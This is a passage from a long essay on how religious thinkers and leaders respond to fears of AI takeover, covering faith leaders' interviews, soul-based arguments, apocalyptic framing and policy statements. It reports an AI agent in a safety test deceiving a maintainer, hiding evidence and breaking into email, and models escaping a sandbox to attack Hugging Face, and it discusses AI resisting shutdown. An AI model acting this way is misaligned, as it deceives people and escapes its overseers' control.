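The share of religious people who expect extinction is harder to estimate. No large majority of the public expects it, so a similar calculation would give no useful minimum. A pollster could find out cheaply by adding a question on religion to an existing survey, or by publishing the results by religion if it already has them.

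### What British faith leaders fear

Interviews can show the reasons for such answers. For *Resilience, Religion and Robots*, a Coventry University report, Fenton and Shannahan (2026) interviewed 28 leaders from all the major faiths in Britain between mid-2025 and early 2026. They wanted to know how religious leaders understood AI, which the British government lists in its National Risk Register as a "chronic risk", meaning one that develops slowly and wears a society down.

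The leaders described similar risks. They feared that people would come to depend on chatbots for companionship or spiritual guidance and withdraw from their communities, and several mentioned cases in which addictive use had led to self-harm, radicalisation or harm to others. Many worried that chatbots invent answers, which is especially serious when someone asks about scripture. Fenton and Shannahan use the term "generative syncretism" for cases where a chatbot's invented statements about doctrine contradict an established tradition. Others were troubled by the politics of AI companies and the environmental impact of data centres.

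Most were not hostile to AI itself and broadly supported using it to take minutes or write letters. Some had used it to help with sermons and prayers, which others thought people should write themselves. Almost all insisted that nobody should regard AI as conscious or human. The strictest rule came from the Shiromani Gurdwara Parbandhak Committee, the governing body of Sikh temples in India, which has banned the use of generative AI anywhere in the world to depict Sikh gurus or sacred texts.

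Almost all the leaders doubted that large technology companies would put the public before profit. Many compared AI with social media, which governments were slow to regulate, and wanted faith groups to have a say in the rules for AI. This distrust gives them a reason to support outside scrutiny of the companies, whether or not they accept forecasts of disaster. It could also lead them to dismiss the companies' own warnings, as Merrifield was inclined to do.

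The interviews are poor evidence of what religious leaders think about extinction. Fenton and Shannahan chose to focus on present effects instead of speculative future ones, and they finished before the July 2026 attack, so the leaders may have had views on an AI takeover that the interviews did not elicit. Twenty-eight people cannot represent British religion, and leaders who agree to an interview about AI have probably thought about it more than most. Their congregations may also behave differently. If British worshippers resemble the Americans whom Zheng and colleagues surveyed, those who pray and attend services most often are also the most likely to ask a chatbot for moral advice, despite their leaders' unease.

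## Whether a machine without a soul can still be dangerous

Almost all the British faith leaders Fenton and Shannahan interviewed insisted that AI is neither conscious nor human. Some believers go further and conclude that a machine could never overpower people because it does not truly think. They can then dismiss Christiano's forecast without relying on any promise that God will intervene. Häggström thought that paragraph 99 of Leo's encyclical, on what AI lacks, made this conclusion easy to reach.

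### The case that machines only imitate thought

*What Hath Silicon Valley to Do with Jerusalem?*, a June 2026 blog post, introduces *Image and Artifact*, a statement that sets out a detailed evangelical version of the case. The post calls the statement tentative and asks readers to correct it. Each of its twenty-four articles affirms one thing and denies another. No church has endorsed the statement, so its weight depends on its arguments.

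The blogger infers from Genesis 2:7, where God breathes life into the first man, that every human soul comes directly from God. Parents conceive a child but cannot make its soul, so the blogger argues that engineers working with circuits certainly can't make one either. On this view, only persons have thought, understanding and will, so a machine that shows every outward sign of them still has none.

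The blogger supports this with a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room and receives questions written in Chinese. He uses a rulebook to choose which symbols to send back. His answers look fluent, but he understands nothing. Searle concluded that following a program is not enough for understanding.

Other religious writers emphasise what people learn by living. In Catholic World Report's *AI Humans and the Real Limits of Machines* (2026), Randall Smith points out that AI has no body or emotions and argues that it cannot acquire tacit knowledge, the part of a skill that experts cannot put into words. The Dalai Lama may be making a similar point when he says that AI cannot keep up with the human mind.

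Together, these arguments make a serious case. People cope with new situations because they understand what things mean, and that understanding comes from living in a body, among other people, with a conscience. We should expect a machine that has only found patterns in other people's words to fail in situations those patterns don't cover, and to have no purposes of its own to pursue against anyone.

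### Whether the lack of a soul limits what a machine can do

Searle's thought experiment does not show that a machine's abilities are limited, because it assumes that the man's answers are as good as a Chinese speaker's. If someone passed in a question about how to break into a bank's computers, his reply would work just as well even though he did not understand the question. The blogger seems to recognise this, since *Image and Artifact* describes machines as "formidable" in their narrow competences and says it is not predicting what engineers will achieve.

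Smith does claim a limit that will persist "no matter how the technology develops". He argues that nobody can put experts' skill into a machine because experts cannot reduce it to rules. This was a good objection to the expert systems of the 1980s, which programmers filled with rules collected from doctors and other specialists. Developers now train models on examples or by trial and error, so nobody has to state the rules. In 2017 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself, without studying any human games, and then won all 100 games against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol.

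Smith's example also weakens his argument. After the Commonwealth Foundation announced the regional winners of its 2026 short story prize, readers began to suspect that AI had written several of them. They noticed similes that made no sense, such as "The girl smiled like sunrise over a sink." Smith concludes that machines, like con men, can simulate expertise for people who lack it. But con men do real harm, and they only need to fool people for long enough to do it.

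Smith also thinks that a machine without emotions cannot understand beings who have them. The UK AI Security Institute's 2026 test is evidence that such a machine can still manipulate people. According to Field, the Claude agent invented a user to defend its malicious code, hid the evidence of what it had done, and broke into the maintainer's email. It may have felt nothing, but it correctly expected social pressure to influence people and acted on that. In the July attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI's models used a previously unknown software flaw, which they can hardly have copied from a published description.

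The Stream's *Will AI See Humanity as Termites* summarises the argument in *Soulless Intelligence* (2024), a book by the engineers Bryan and Greg Trilli, that a machine without a soul cannot take over. The Trillis borrow Aquinas's three kinds of soul. A vegetative soul enables growth and reproduction, a sensitive soul enables perception, and a rational soul, which only humans have, enables reason and understanding. A robot has none of these by nature. The Trillis conclude that without an autonomous soul, a global AI system could not suddenly become conscious and intentional and take over the world.

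A reader of Benanti's *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* gave a good reply to the argument that a machine without a soul cannot be dangerous. Even if humans have souls and AI systems do not, the reader wrote, that "doesn't mean we know what exactly souls *do*". If the theory is that only a being with a rational soul can plan or deceive, then a machine that does either is evidence against it. If a soul makes no difference to what an observer would see, then a machine's lack of one does not protect anyone.

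A believer could still say that the soul matters for some ability that machines have not yet shown. That may be true, but it is a prediction about engineering that any new model could prove wrong, so it should not have the certainty of a doctrine.

### What a system needs in order to pursue a goal

The Trillis make a better point about purposes. Aquinas held that things without knowledge move towards an end only when a being with knowledge directs them, as an archer directs an arrow. A follower of Aquinas could say that an AI system likewise has no ends except those its makers give it.

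If that is right, developers who train a system on a score that rewards the wrong thing are like the archer aiming at the wrong target without noticing. Nobody told the agent in the UK test to deceive the maintainer, but deception helped it complete its challenge. The definition of an AI takeover that Wells quotes from Christiano does not require the systems to be conscious.

Hinton likewise separates intelligence from wanting what people want. A religious listener may object to the word "wanting", because people feel their wants and a machine may feel nothing. But Hinton's warning requires only that a system select actions because they bring about a certain result. A chess program does this when it chooses moves that lead to checkmate and finds another route if its opponent blocks the first. It can beat a world champion without wanting to win in any sense Leo would recognise. How dangerous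 a system is depends on which result it selects actions for, how well it selects them and what it has access to. Elijah of Chelm's fear that his golem would destroy the world did not depend on what it felt.

Lacking a conscience makes a machine more dangerous. Leo says AI has no conscience, and Spencer (2025), in *Superintelligence May Be Smart, but it Will Never Be Divine*, argues that an intelligence that cannot fear the Lord cannot be wise. Both may be right, but conscience and the fear of God also keep many capable people from doing harm. If a machine can never have either, its makers need another reliable way to restrain it.

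Spencer calls a superintelligence that ignored God "severely limited" because it would miss the pattern of God's activity in history and so could not judge what events mean. He explicitly says that it is possible to be intelligent without knowing God. He also remarks that the Tower of Babel, the greatest human achievement, was so small beside God that he had to come down to see it. The comparison is a fair warning against being in awe of a superintelligence, but it does not help people who have to live alongside a machine that is much smaller than God and still much more capable than they are.

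Spencer had a technical reason for doubt. In November 2025 he wrote that training models on ever more text was bringing diminishing returns, and that he expected only gradual gains from the later stages of training. Ten months later Amodei reported that progress had become drastically faster. Spencer had acknowledged that his forecast might be wrong, and his faith did not depend on it.

### David Watts on materialism and electricity

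The biophysicist David Watts, speaking to Evangelicals Now, called the belief that superintelligence is inevitable a myth "based upon a materialist worldview". Materialists believe that only matter exists and that the mind is just what the brain does, which gives them a reason to think engineers could build a mind from other materials.

Watts is right that superintelligence is not inevitable, since people could decide not to build it. Leo told the scientists at the Vatican much the same. But the warnings do not depend on inevitability, because even a one in ten chance would be alarming. They do not depend on materialism either. A Christian who believes that every human being has an immortal soul can also believe that a machine without one might outperform people at hacking, planning and persuasion, and a materialist can think that such a machine is centuries away.

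Watts also argued on practical grounds that superintelligence could completely replace humanity only with robots, which run on electricity, whereas humans lived without it for millennia. He is right that a system that killed everyone would need some way to keep its power stations running. This is a reason to expect that a system able to plan ahead would not kill everyone until it had robots good enough to replace human workers. It also gives such a system a reason to protect its power supply from people who want to switch it off.

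Cutting off the electricity would be a terrible defence. About a billion people were alive in 1800, before there were any power stations, and more than eight billion now rely on electricity for clean water, refrigerated food and hospitals. Watts concedes that losing it would be "significant for our present lifestyles", but this understates the harm, because billions of people might die even if humanity survived. Amodei's essay also discusses biological weapons made with AI's help, and a virus can spread without robots or electricity.

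Watts also thought it highly probable that superintelligent robots would split into rival factions and threaten one another with mutual destruction. This would be little comfort to people living among them, since civilians suffer in wars between human powers. The argument also concedes a great deal by assuming that machines have learned human selfishness and can fight for their own side. The agents in the July attack did cooperate, but they all belonged to one company, so their cooperation is little evidence of how rival companies' systems would behave.

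### Dignity, responsibility and moral status

The reply that a system needs only to pursue goals effectively is about danger, so it leaves most of the religious claims standing.

The blogger grounds human dignity in the image of God, which belongs to every human being whatever their "capacity, usefulness, or intelligence". If dignity depended on being the cleverest creatures on earth, a superintelligence would take it away. On the blogger's view, people would keep their worth even if a machine did everything better, and endangering their lives would be just as wrong.

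Human responsibility also remains, and it becomes heavier. Article VIII of *Image and Artifact* holds developers and users answerable for the consequences they "foresee or ought to foresee", even if a system acts autonomously or nobody can see how it works. The blogger adds that "the machine did it" will be no defence before the judgment seat of Christ. An essay in The Anglican's *Before we rewrite theology for AI* likewise says, "We are responsible for what we build." However, an AI system may pursue an end that nobody chose, so the blogger's claim that people choose the ends to which they direct a tool needs correcting. The system's makers can still be responsible for having trained it carelessly.

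Whether a being has moral status, meaning that its interests count for its own sake, has little to do with whether it is dangerous. A tiger can suffer and a virus presumably can't, but both can kill. So the argument that AI could take over gives believers no reason to stop denying that AI systems are persons. That belief could even make precautions easier, because deleting a dangerous model would then wrong nobody. The Anglican essay resists talk of AI as humanity's offspring, since the idea that these systems could be alive is "entirely conjectural", but it still welcomes a discussion with Kawuki Mukasa about alignment, though it questions his other views.

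In one article of *Image and Artifact*, the blogger denies that "men are the mere subjects of the machines they have made" and adds that the future belongs to God. This could be a prediction that machines will never rule people. If so, it contradicts the promise not to prophesy about engineering, and Hinton's observation that less intelligent systems seldom control more intelligent ones in nature is evidence against it. It could also mean that no machine could be the final ruler of history, which is a statement of faith in providence. That belief is compatible with a long period of AI rule, just as God's promise to Abraham was compatible with centuries of slavery.

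### Treating the work of human hands as divine

James McGrath, a New Testament scholar who blogs on Patheos, thinks that people who talk about rogue machines are focusing on the wrong danger. In *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026), he writes that he worries less that AI will wake up and turn against people than that "humans will treat the work of their hands as divine". A week later, in *Agentic AI Apocalypse?* (2026), he wrote that AI agents are not Skynet, the computer system that tries to exterminate humanity in the *Terminator* films, and that readers should instead pay attention to "the Humans Holding the Keys".

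McGrath is right not to worry about the film version, in which a machine becomes sentient and rebels. Christiano doesn't fear that either, but a system that feels no resentment could still take control because control helped it complete a task. Humans were in control at OpenAI in July, and its models still got out.

Idolatry, the danger McGrath prefers to stress, is real, and it makes an AI takeover more likely. *Antiqua et Nova* had already connected idolatry with handing over control. John Wyatt explains the connection in an interview with the Beatrice Institute. The institute's summary cites Isaiah's mockery of people who bow to wooden idols, which have no power yet gain "a strange power over us". William Jones applies this to AI in the article on a Seventh-day Adventist Church website. He describes people who already bow to their phones more often than a monk prays, and he expects humanity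 to cede control to machines gradually, even without a sudden leap in their abilities.

A system that people revered would have an easier time than the agent in the UK test, which had to invent a supporter. Real admirers could run copies of it, give it money and accounts, and oppose anyone who wanted to shut it down. An essay from The Hastings Center, a bioethics institute, warns that nothing becomes good merely because an AI chose it, and that an AI that had taken over its own design might be more likely to subjugate or annihilate humans than to choose the good. Worshippers would struggle to notice such a choice, since they might have stopped checking the system's advice.

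Concern about idolatry can still compete with concern about AI's dangers. Worrying about AI is not itself idolatry, just as an engineer who fears that a dam will burst does not worship the dam. But a churchgoer might conclude that it is, because the blogger warns against giving a machine the fear, as well as the trust, that belongs to God. A church that taught only about idolatry might also leave its members thinking that AI is safe for anyone who does not revere it. Isaiah's idols were no threat to a man who stopped bowing to them, but OpenAI's models entered Hugging Face's servers without anyone worshipping them.

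## Whether fear of AI catastrophe is itself a religious story

McGrath and Jones accuse people of treating AI as a god. Some scholars of religion go further and argue that the whole debate over AI, both the fear and the hope, retells an old Jewish and Christian story in which a break in history is coming soon, a power greater than humanity will decide everyone's fate, and some people will pass into a better world. If warnings about AI come from that story, a sceptic may feel entitled to dismiss them as they would dismiss preachers' predicted dates for the end of the world.

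### Geraci's "Apocalyptic AI"

Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, made the best-known case for this view in *Apocalyptic AI* (2008). He identifies three elements of early Jewish and Christian apocalyptic thought: alienation within the world, desire for a heavenly new world, and the transformation of human beings to live there in purified bodies. He finds all three in popular books by the roboticist Hans Moravec and by Ray Kurzweil.

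Geraci (2010), in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI*, compares the futurists Moravec and Kurzweil with ancient apocalyptic believers. The believers felt alienated because evil seemed to rule the world, while Moravec and Kurzweil feel alienated by bodies that learn slowly, forget quickly and die. The believers trusted God to end their suffering soon, while the futurists trust evolution and the exponential improvement of computers. The believers expected glorified bodies in God's kingdom, and the futurists expect people to copy, or "upload", their minds into machines and live for ever as software. The futurists also expect a resurrection, in which powerful computers simulate the dead so accurately that the copies count as the same people.

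Geraci contrasts this with Japan, where Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when factories installed their first robots. The roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have Buddha-nature, the potential for buddhahood. Geraci concludes that a culture's religion affects how it receives technology. That is plausible, but Japan and the United States differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much of the effect is due to religion.

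Moravec and Kurzweil mostly looked forward to the future they predicted, so Geraci's account fits AI utopia better than AI doom. Others have extended it to doom. The Korea Daily's *AI Doomsday* (2026) reports a British debate in which Beth Singler, who studies digital religion at the University of Zurich, compared the Rapture, in which God lifts believers to heaven, with the Singularity, the moment when machine intelligence surpasses ours. She argued that even stories of human extinction often expect a new world to follow the old one. Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, made a similar complaint to the historian Nils Gilman. Gilman's *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* (2026) reports that Kelly finds it "kind of silly" that people expect AI either to make everyone immortal or to kill everyone, with nothing in between.

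### The hope in ancient apocalypses

"Apocalypse" comes from a Greek word for unveiling, and ancient apocalyptic writers mostly revealed good news. They wrote under Greek and Roman rule, for people who thought evil was winning. In 1 Enoch, a Jewish work of that period, the righteous complain that they "hoped to be the head and have become the tail". But in the same book, as in Revelation, a new heaven will replace the old one. In *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci calls such believers fundamentally optimistic. He thinks Hollywood's "apocalyptic" films should be called eschatological, because they show the end of the world without the new one.

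By that standard, Hinton's warning of extinction is not apocalyptic. Nobody in it receives justice, and there is no better world for the faithful to enter. The religious pattern fits the belief that an AI system with the right goals would bring paradise and one with the wrong goals would bring ruin. Many people who fear AI believe this, but they could give up the hope of paradise and keep the fear, which rests on separate arguments.

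### Toby Ord and the climate scientists

Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher, estimated in *The Precipice* (2020) that misaligned AI had about a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe within a century, and climate change about 0.1%. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that a student of philosophy and religion posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that a religious pattern led Ord to overestimate the risk from AI.

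The student compares evangelical prophecy, climate science and AI forecasting. Evangelicals who predicted the end have always been wrong. Climate scientists have a good record, since all 17 models in one assessment correctly projected warming and 10 matched its observed rate. AI researchers have a poor record. In 1973 a British report by James Lighthill found most of them disappointed with 25 years of work, and Japan's Fifth Generation project, which cost $850 million, ended in 1992 having achieved little. The student adds that people who fear superintelligence, like evangelicals, expect a sudden break with history, whereas climate scientists extend processes that anyone can observe. The student draws on Geraci to explain why AI researchers keep promising too much.

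However, the climate models' success in predicting temperatures does not show that Ord's 0.1% is too low. Ord does not dispute those predictions, and his figure is the chance that warming will destroy humanity's future. As one commenter noted, it is not clear that most climate scientists predict extinction. The AI researchers' failures were mostly errors about speed, which are better evidence about when powerful systems will arrive than about whether they will be safe.

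Another commenter pointed out that recent forecasts had often been too cautious, as when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in 2016. The student agreed that this made AI risk somewhat more credible, and said the most important evidence would be a general AI in containment, especially one that had almost escaped. The student would then put AI ahead of climate change. In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped their sandbox. People can dispute whether those models count as general AI, but that dispute is about evidence, and the resemblance to prophecy does not help settle it.

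### What a resemblance can show

An engineer who warns the people of a valley that a dam is about to burst, and that they must leave or drown, is repeating the story of Noah. The dam may still burst, and people have to inspect it to find out. Lawfare's review of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reduces the case for AI doom to three open questions that a scholar of Revelation has no special advantage in answering: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system.

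A sceptic can reply that some kinds of claim are nearly always false. In the comments on *The AI Messiah*, another post on the forum, its author gives the example of claims that "a god-like creature is coming, possibly quite soon", with heaven on earth for those who prepare and death for those who don't. A commenter responded with warnings that would have sounded hysterical but been right: a physicist in 1942 might have warned of atomic weapons, a doctor in January 2020 of a pandemic, and an Aztec scout in 1519 of strangers in giant boats. This list is as selective as the sceptic's, because it leaves out the false alarms. Since people can place the same warning in either group, the commenter concluded that such "base-rate tennis" should change people's minds much less than studying the details.

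The resemblance between AI warnings and religious stories matters when people rely on experts' opinions instead of judging the arguments themselves. Suppose someone starts with a 10% estimate that AI is gravely dangerous. If experts would raise the alarm 90% of the time when the danger was real and 30% of the time when it was not, hearing the alarm should raise the estimate to 25%. Now suppose that a familiar religious story makes experts prone to false alarms, so that they would raise one 60% of the time when there was no danger. The estimate should then rise only to about 14%. If they would raise the alarm equally often either way, it should stay at 10%. The resemblance can therefore weaken the experts' testimony, but it is no reason to go below the starting estimate or to discount the results of tests on AI systems.

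In *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, Ball (2026), a science writer, argues that the right response to the warnings is to challenge their framing rather than their probabilities, because the AI industry has imposed the story on everyone else. Ball is right that companies influence which dangers people discuss. But a flawed framing does not make a 10% chance of extinction any smaller, so a critic who wants to refute that estimate has to address it directly.

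Stephen Croft, a former Bishop of Oxford, argued in the debate with Singler that people should not dismiss the risks as myth, whatever religious language surrounds them. Singler was asking why people talk about AI only in terms of salvation or annihilation, not denying the danger. She has observed that prophecies of doom also served to criticise how people were living. Some people who warn about AI dislike the religious style too. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei urges people not to think about AI risks "in a quasi-religious way".

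### Moynihan on apocalypse and extinction

The historian of ideas Thomas Moynihan, who has worked at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, accepts much of the comparison with religion but still takes the danger seriously. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he finds medieval counterparts for both sides of the AI debate. He compares "accelerationists", who want AI to develop without regulation, to the Brethren of the Free Spirit, who thought they could become divine by throwing off moral restraint. He likens the distinction between unaligned and aligned superintelligence to the one theologians such as William of Ockham drew between what God could do by his absolute power and what he has chosen to do in an orderly world.

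Moynihan then asks what a religious ancestry proves, drawing on an earlier debate about progress. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress was Christian eschatology in disguise and therefore illegitimate. Hans Blumenberg replied in 1964 that people developed the idea of progress because the end of the world kept failing to arrive, which let them feel that they were making their own history. But Christianity had also left them expecting an answer to every question, so they stretched a reasonable idea to cover history's final purpose. Moynihan suspects that some people are similarly stretching a reasonable fear of existential risk into a hope that aligned AI will settle every question permanently. He now prefers to make the world "survivable rather than solved", and admits that he overreached in the same way at the end of his own book on extinction.

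Moynihan (2020) considers extinction a modern idea, and *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* traces how it became thinkable. Ancient philosophers described destroyed worlds but expected whatever was lost to return eventually. Around 1700, Edmond Halley speculated that a comet might once have destroyed all life, but he assumed that a new creation had followed. In the 1770s Baron d'Holbach wrote that if the earth were destroyed, our species would vanish with it for good. By then Joseph Lalande was applying probability to collisions with comets. In Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* (1826), nature carries on after a plague wipes out humanity, and in 1844 Vladimir Odoevsky imagined people destroying themselves. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good suggested that an AI might improve itself repeatedly and leave people far behind.

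Moynihan writes that apocalypse secures "a sense of an ending", while extinction means "the ending of sense". Salon (2023) goes further, arguing that for most Christians before modern times, asking whether humanity could go extinct was like asking whether circles could have corners. That is too strong, because by Moynihan's own timeline theologians around 1300 were already imagining a world without human minds, though they thought God would never make one. They seem to have ruled it out more because they trusted in providence than because they found the idea contradictory.

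If a religious origin were enough to discredit the fear that humanity might not survive, it would also discredit the feeling that humanity is bound to survive. For centuries, many people reassured themselves that the universe would always contain something like humanity. The theologian Edward Nares could still write "Here then is no extinction for us" after geologists had shown that whole species had vanished.

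### Telling a forecast from a prophecy

A better way to sort warnings is by how people make and defend them. A useful forecast has a stated mechanism, so others can look for flaws in it before the event. It includes dated predictions that can turn out to be wrong, and its makers revise it when the evidence goes against it. Halley did all three in 1705, when he used Newton's physics to predict the return of a comet, which reappeared in 1758, after his death.

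*AI 2027* is a good test case because its form is so close to the religious pattern. In this scenario, which the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, companies race to build superintelligence. In one ending, AI systems kill almost everyone, and in the other, people keep control and enjoy immense prosperity. But the scenario gives an explicit mechanism, which starts when AI learns to write software as well as the best engineers and combines recursive self-improvement with misalignment.

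The scenario also gives dates for its predictions, and its makers check them. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) finds that measured progress had reached about 65% of the predicted pace. Had that pace continued, the events the scenario places at the end of 2027 would have happened around the middle of 2029. According to FutureSearch (2026), a forecasting firm that had expected slower progress, the scenario's forecasters moved their dates later during 2025, towards the firm's view, and earlier again in early 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports another slight shift towards earlier dates, along with changes to the model behind them. But these grades cover how fast AI is improving, and they are not evidence that a superintelligence would turn on people, which remains the least tested step.

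The fairest end-times prediction to choose is one that took dates seriously. William Miller, an American farmer and Baptist preacher, started from a verse in Daniel that says the sanctuary will be cleansed after 2,300 days. He read the days as years, counted from 457 BC, and concluded that Christ would return in about 1843. When that prediction failed, his followers corrected his calculation for the lack of a year zero between 1 BC and AD 1, and settled on 22 October 1844.

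Miller's prediction was precise enough to fail, which makes it better than Archbishop Wulfstan of York's. In 1014 Wulfstan told the English that the world was "nearing the end", as Robbins (2026) recalls in *The AI Apocalypse is Extremely Boring Now*, but he gave no date. When Miller's date passed, he admitted his mistake about it, though he went on expecting Christ soon. Some of his followers decided instead that the date was right and that Christ had begun a new work in heaven that day, which nobody on earth could check. Miller also gave no mechanism for his prediction. A God who acts freely doesn't need one, but without one, people could examine only Miller's reading of Daniel before the day came.

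Warnings about AI can fail this test too. In *If Anyone Builds it, Everyone Dies review*, Shariatmadari (2025) recalls that Yudkowsky once said nanotechnology would destroy humanity "no later than 2010". Mechanize's *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* objects that the book, by Yudkowsky and Soares, relies on parables and offers no theory that data could refute. Shariatmadari also observes that a serial doom-monger may still be right, so a failed date is a reason to trust the forecaster less but doesn't prove the danger is unreal.

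If a forecast of human extinction came true, no one would be left to check it, so the evidence has to come from earlier developments. These include whether AI systems are taking over research at the predicted speed, whether they pursue goals that nobody gave them, and whether their makers can stop them when they do.

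## What religious leaders have asked governments and AI companies to do

Since 2020, religious leaders have pressed the people who build and regulate AI in a series of joint statements and open letters. Some asked for rules on how people use AI, a few for slower development, and others for a ban on building certain systems. The statements backed by the widest range of religions have mostly asked for rules on use. Religious leaders made their firmest demands in documents they signed alongside scientists and politicians.

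### Rules on use

The Pontifical Academy for Life wrote the Rome Call for AI Ethics, the oldest of these documents. IBM signed it when the Vatican launched it in 2020, and representatives of Judaism, Christianity and Islam signed together in 2023 (Murphy, 2024, *IBM reaffirms its commitment to the Rome Call for AI ethics*). Signatories promise to follow six principles: transparency, inclusion, accountability, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy.

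Sixteen more signatories joined them in Hiroshima on 10 July 2024, at a meeting of eleven world religions described in the Vatican's *AI Ethics for Peace* (2024). The new signatories included Buddhists, Hindus, Zoroastrians and Bahá'ís, according to USCCB's *Pope asks world's religions to push for ethical AI development* (2024). Christian Today's *In Hiroshima, the Vatican joined religious leaders to change the narrative* (2024) reports that participants preferred to stress how AI could help build peace, although the atomic bombing of the city in 1945 made human extinction an obvious topic. In a separate appeal, they asked people to use AI only for the good of humanity and the planet, and governments to end all armed conflicts immediately.

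The Rome Call is a promise, and nobody inspects the signatories or penalises them for breaking it. A company could apply the principles carefully to a hiring tool while training a much stronger model that it could not control. The principle of reliability would count against such a model if the company took it seriously, but the company decides what counts as reliable.

Christian and Jewish leaders went a little further in a joint statement in Rome on 23 October 2025. The signatories include Walter Kim, president of the National Association of Evangelicals, and Johnnie Moore of the Congress of Christian Leaders (*Christian Daily*, *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders*). In the abstract of the *Joint Statement on AI Ethics* (Rome Summit on AI Ethics, 2025), they call on governments, businesses and people of faith to ensure that AI "is and will remain secure,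 safe, ethical, and under responsible human control". The words "will remain" extend this request to future systems, but the abstract doesn't specify a test that a company must pass before building one.

At the same summit, Gerrit Gong, a senior leader of The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints, made a narrower request. According to the church's *Elder Gong Invites Faith and Ethics Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence Models* (2025), he wanted developers' models to undergo a "Faith and Ethics AI Evaluation", which would check, among other things, whether they portray religions accurately and respectfully. The request is reasonable, since outsiders often describe the church badly, but a model could pass the evaluation and still resist being switched off.

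In 2025 the National Association of Evangelicals also asked the US Congress, in *Faith Leaders Oppose Federal Moratorium on Artificial Intelligence*, not to stop states from regulating AI. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposed moratorium. Many other groups had opposed it, including state officials from both parties, so the churches cannot claim much of the credit.

The most recent appeal is "Against Personhood for AI", an open letter that the Faith Family Technology Network published in December 2026 after Delaware and Argentina moved towards recognising companies that AI agents operate. Crossmap News' *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (2026) reports that more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders signed it. Gina Christian's *Several US bishops protest legal 'personhood' for AI* (2026) lists Salvatore Cordileone, the archbishop of San Francisco,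 and some OpenAI staff among the signatories. The signatories affirm that imitating human characteristics does not make something a person, that AI systems are "made, not born", and that they have no rights.

Their reasons are close to Leo XIV's, and they warn of harm to young people and society rather than an AI takeover. But their demand has some relevance to takeover risk. An AI system that could legally run a company might hold money, rent computers and hire people, which would help it if it were pursuing the wrong goals. Refusing AI systems legal status would close this lawful route but not illegal ones, since the models that attacked Hugging Face used stolen credentials.

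### Slower development, and the race with China

Hardly any of the joint documents ask for AI to develop more slowly. The clearest religious calls for a slower pace have come from the pope. Wysocki (2026) points out in *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* that he was talking about slowing down well before the industry's own warnings in September.

The closest thing to a joint call from religious leaders is the Rome Declaration of 16 July 2026, which participants signed at the end of the Vatican's summit of Nobel laureates. *Experts, scholars sign Rome declaration for AI, nuclear disarmament* (Adibuah, 2026) quotes its demand to "disarm the next arms race, both AI and nuclear". This implies slowing the race, but the signatories were mainly concerned with the combination of the two technologies. Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026) summarises their fear that AI in nuclear command systems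 would leave people too little time to think in a crisis. Most of the 200 or so participants were scientists, experts and former heads of state, so the declaration was more an appeal hosted by a church than a joint appeal by religions.

Evangelical leaders told President Trump in a letter on 21 May 2025 that they did not want the AI revolution to slow. They wrote of the race to lead it, "There is no alternative. We must win." According to The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*, about a dozen people signed at first, led by Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, who heads a network of Hispanic churches. Perrigo notes that Rodriguez spoke at Trump's first inauguration and that Moore had advised his 2016 campaign. The letter's full text is in the Future of Life Institute's *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025).

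In the same letter, they opposed building smarter-than-human machines that nobody can control. Both views are compatible if winning the race means having the best medical and industrial tools, but they are much harder to reconcile if it means having the most capable general system, because each competitor then has a reason to be first to build the machine the signatories oppose. They did not say which race they meant. They asked Trump for an advisory council, or an existing agency with the same task, that would include people of faith and ethicists and consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They did not ask him to ban anything.

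### Prohibition

Five months later, Moore signed a much stronger demand, the Future of Life Institute's one-sentence *Statement on Superintelligence*, released on 22 October 2025. It asks for a prohibition on developing superintelligence that would stay in place at least until there is broad scientific consensus that this development will be safe and controllable, and strong public buy-in. Bloomberg reported the launch in *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025). The statement has drawn more than 70,000 signatures.

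*Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026) lists Moore, Kim and Paolo Benanti among the notable signatories. Moore called superintelligent machines unnecessary and "unacceptably dangerous and immoral". Kim was more cautious, warning against racing to build them without "clear and morally informed parameters", wording that could equally mean regulation or a ban.

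Benanti had already asked for a ban on superintelligence. On 12 September 2025 he led a working group at the Vatican that included Hinton, Russell, Tegmark and Yoshua Bengio. Its appeal to Pope Leo, *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, asks for moral red lines in AI development, including a prohibition on superintelligence, and asks governments to protect a right to live free from AI intrusion. Benanti later wrote in Transformer that superintelligence must not proceed without sufficient oversight. This sounds milder than a ban, but in the same essay he called for binding treaties and red lines enforced by independent overseers.

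The Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that would end if scientists agreed that a system was safe and the public wanted it. Neither condition is religious, so once both were met, a Christian who thinks that building such a mind is playing God could no longer object on the statement's terms. The statement therefore unites people who think superintelligence is too dangerous for now with people who think it is wrong in principle, and the two groups would disagree about building it if engineers made it safe. The statement also does not specify who would decide that a consensus existed, or how anyone would enforce a ban on a company or country that refused to comply.

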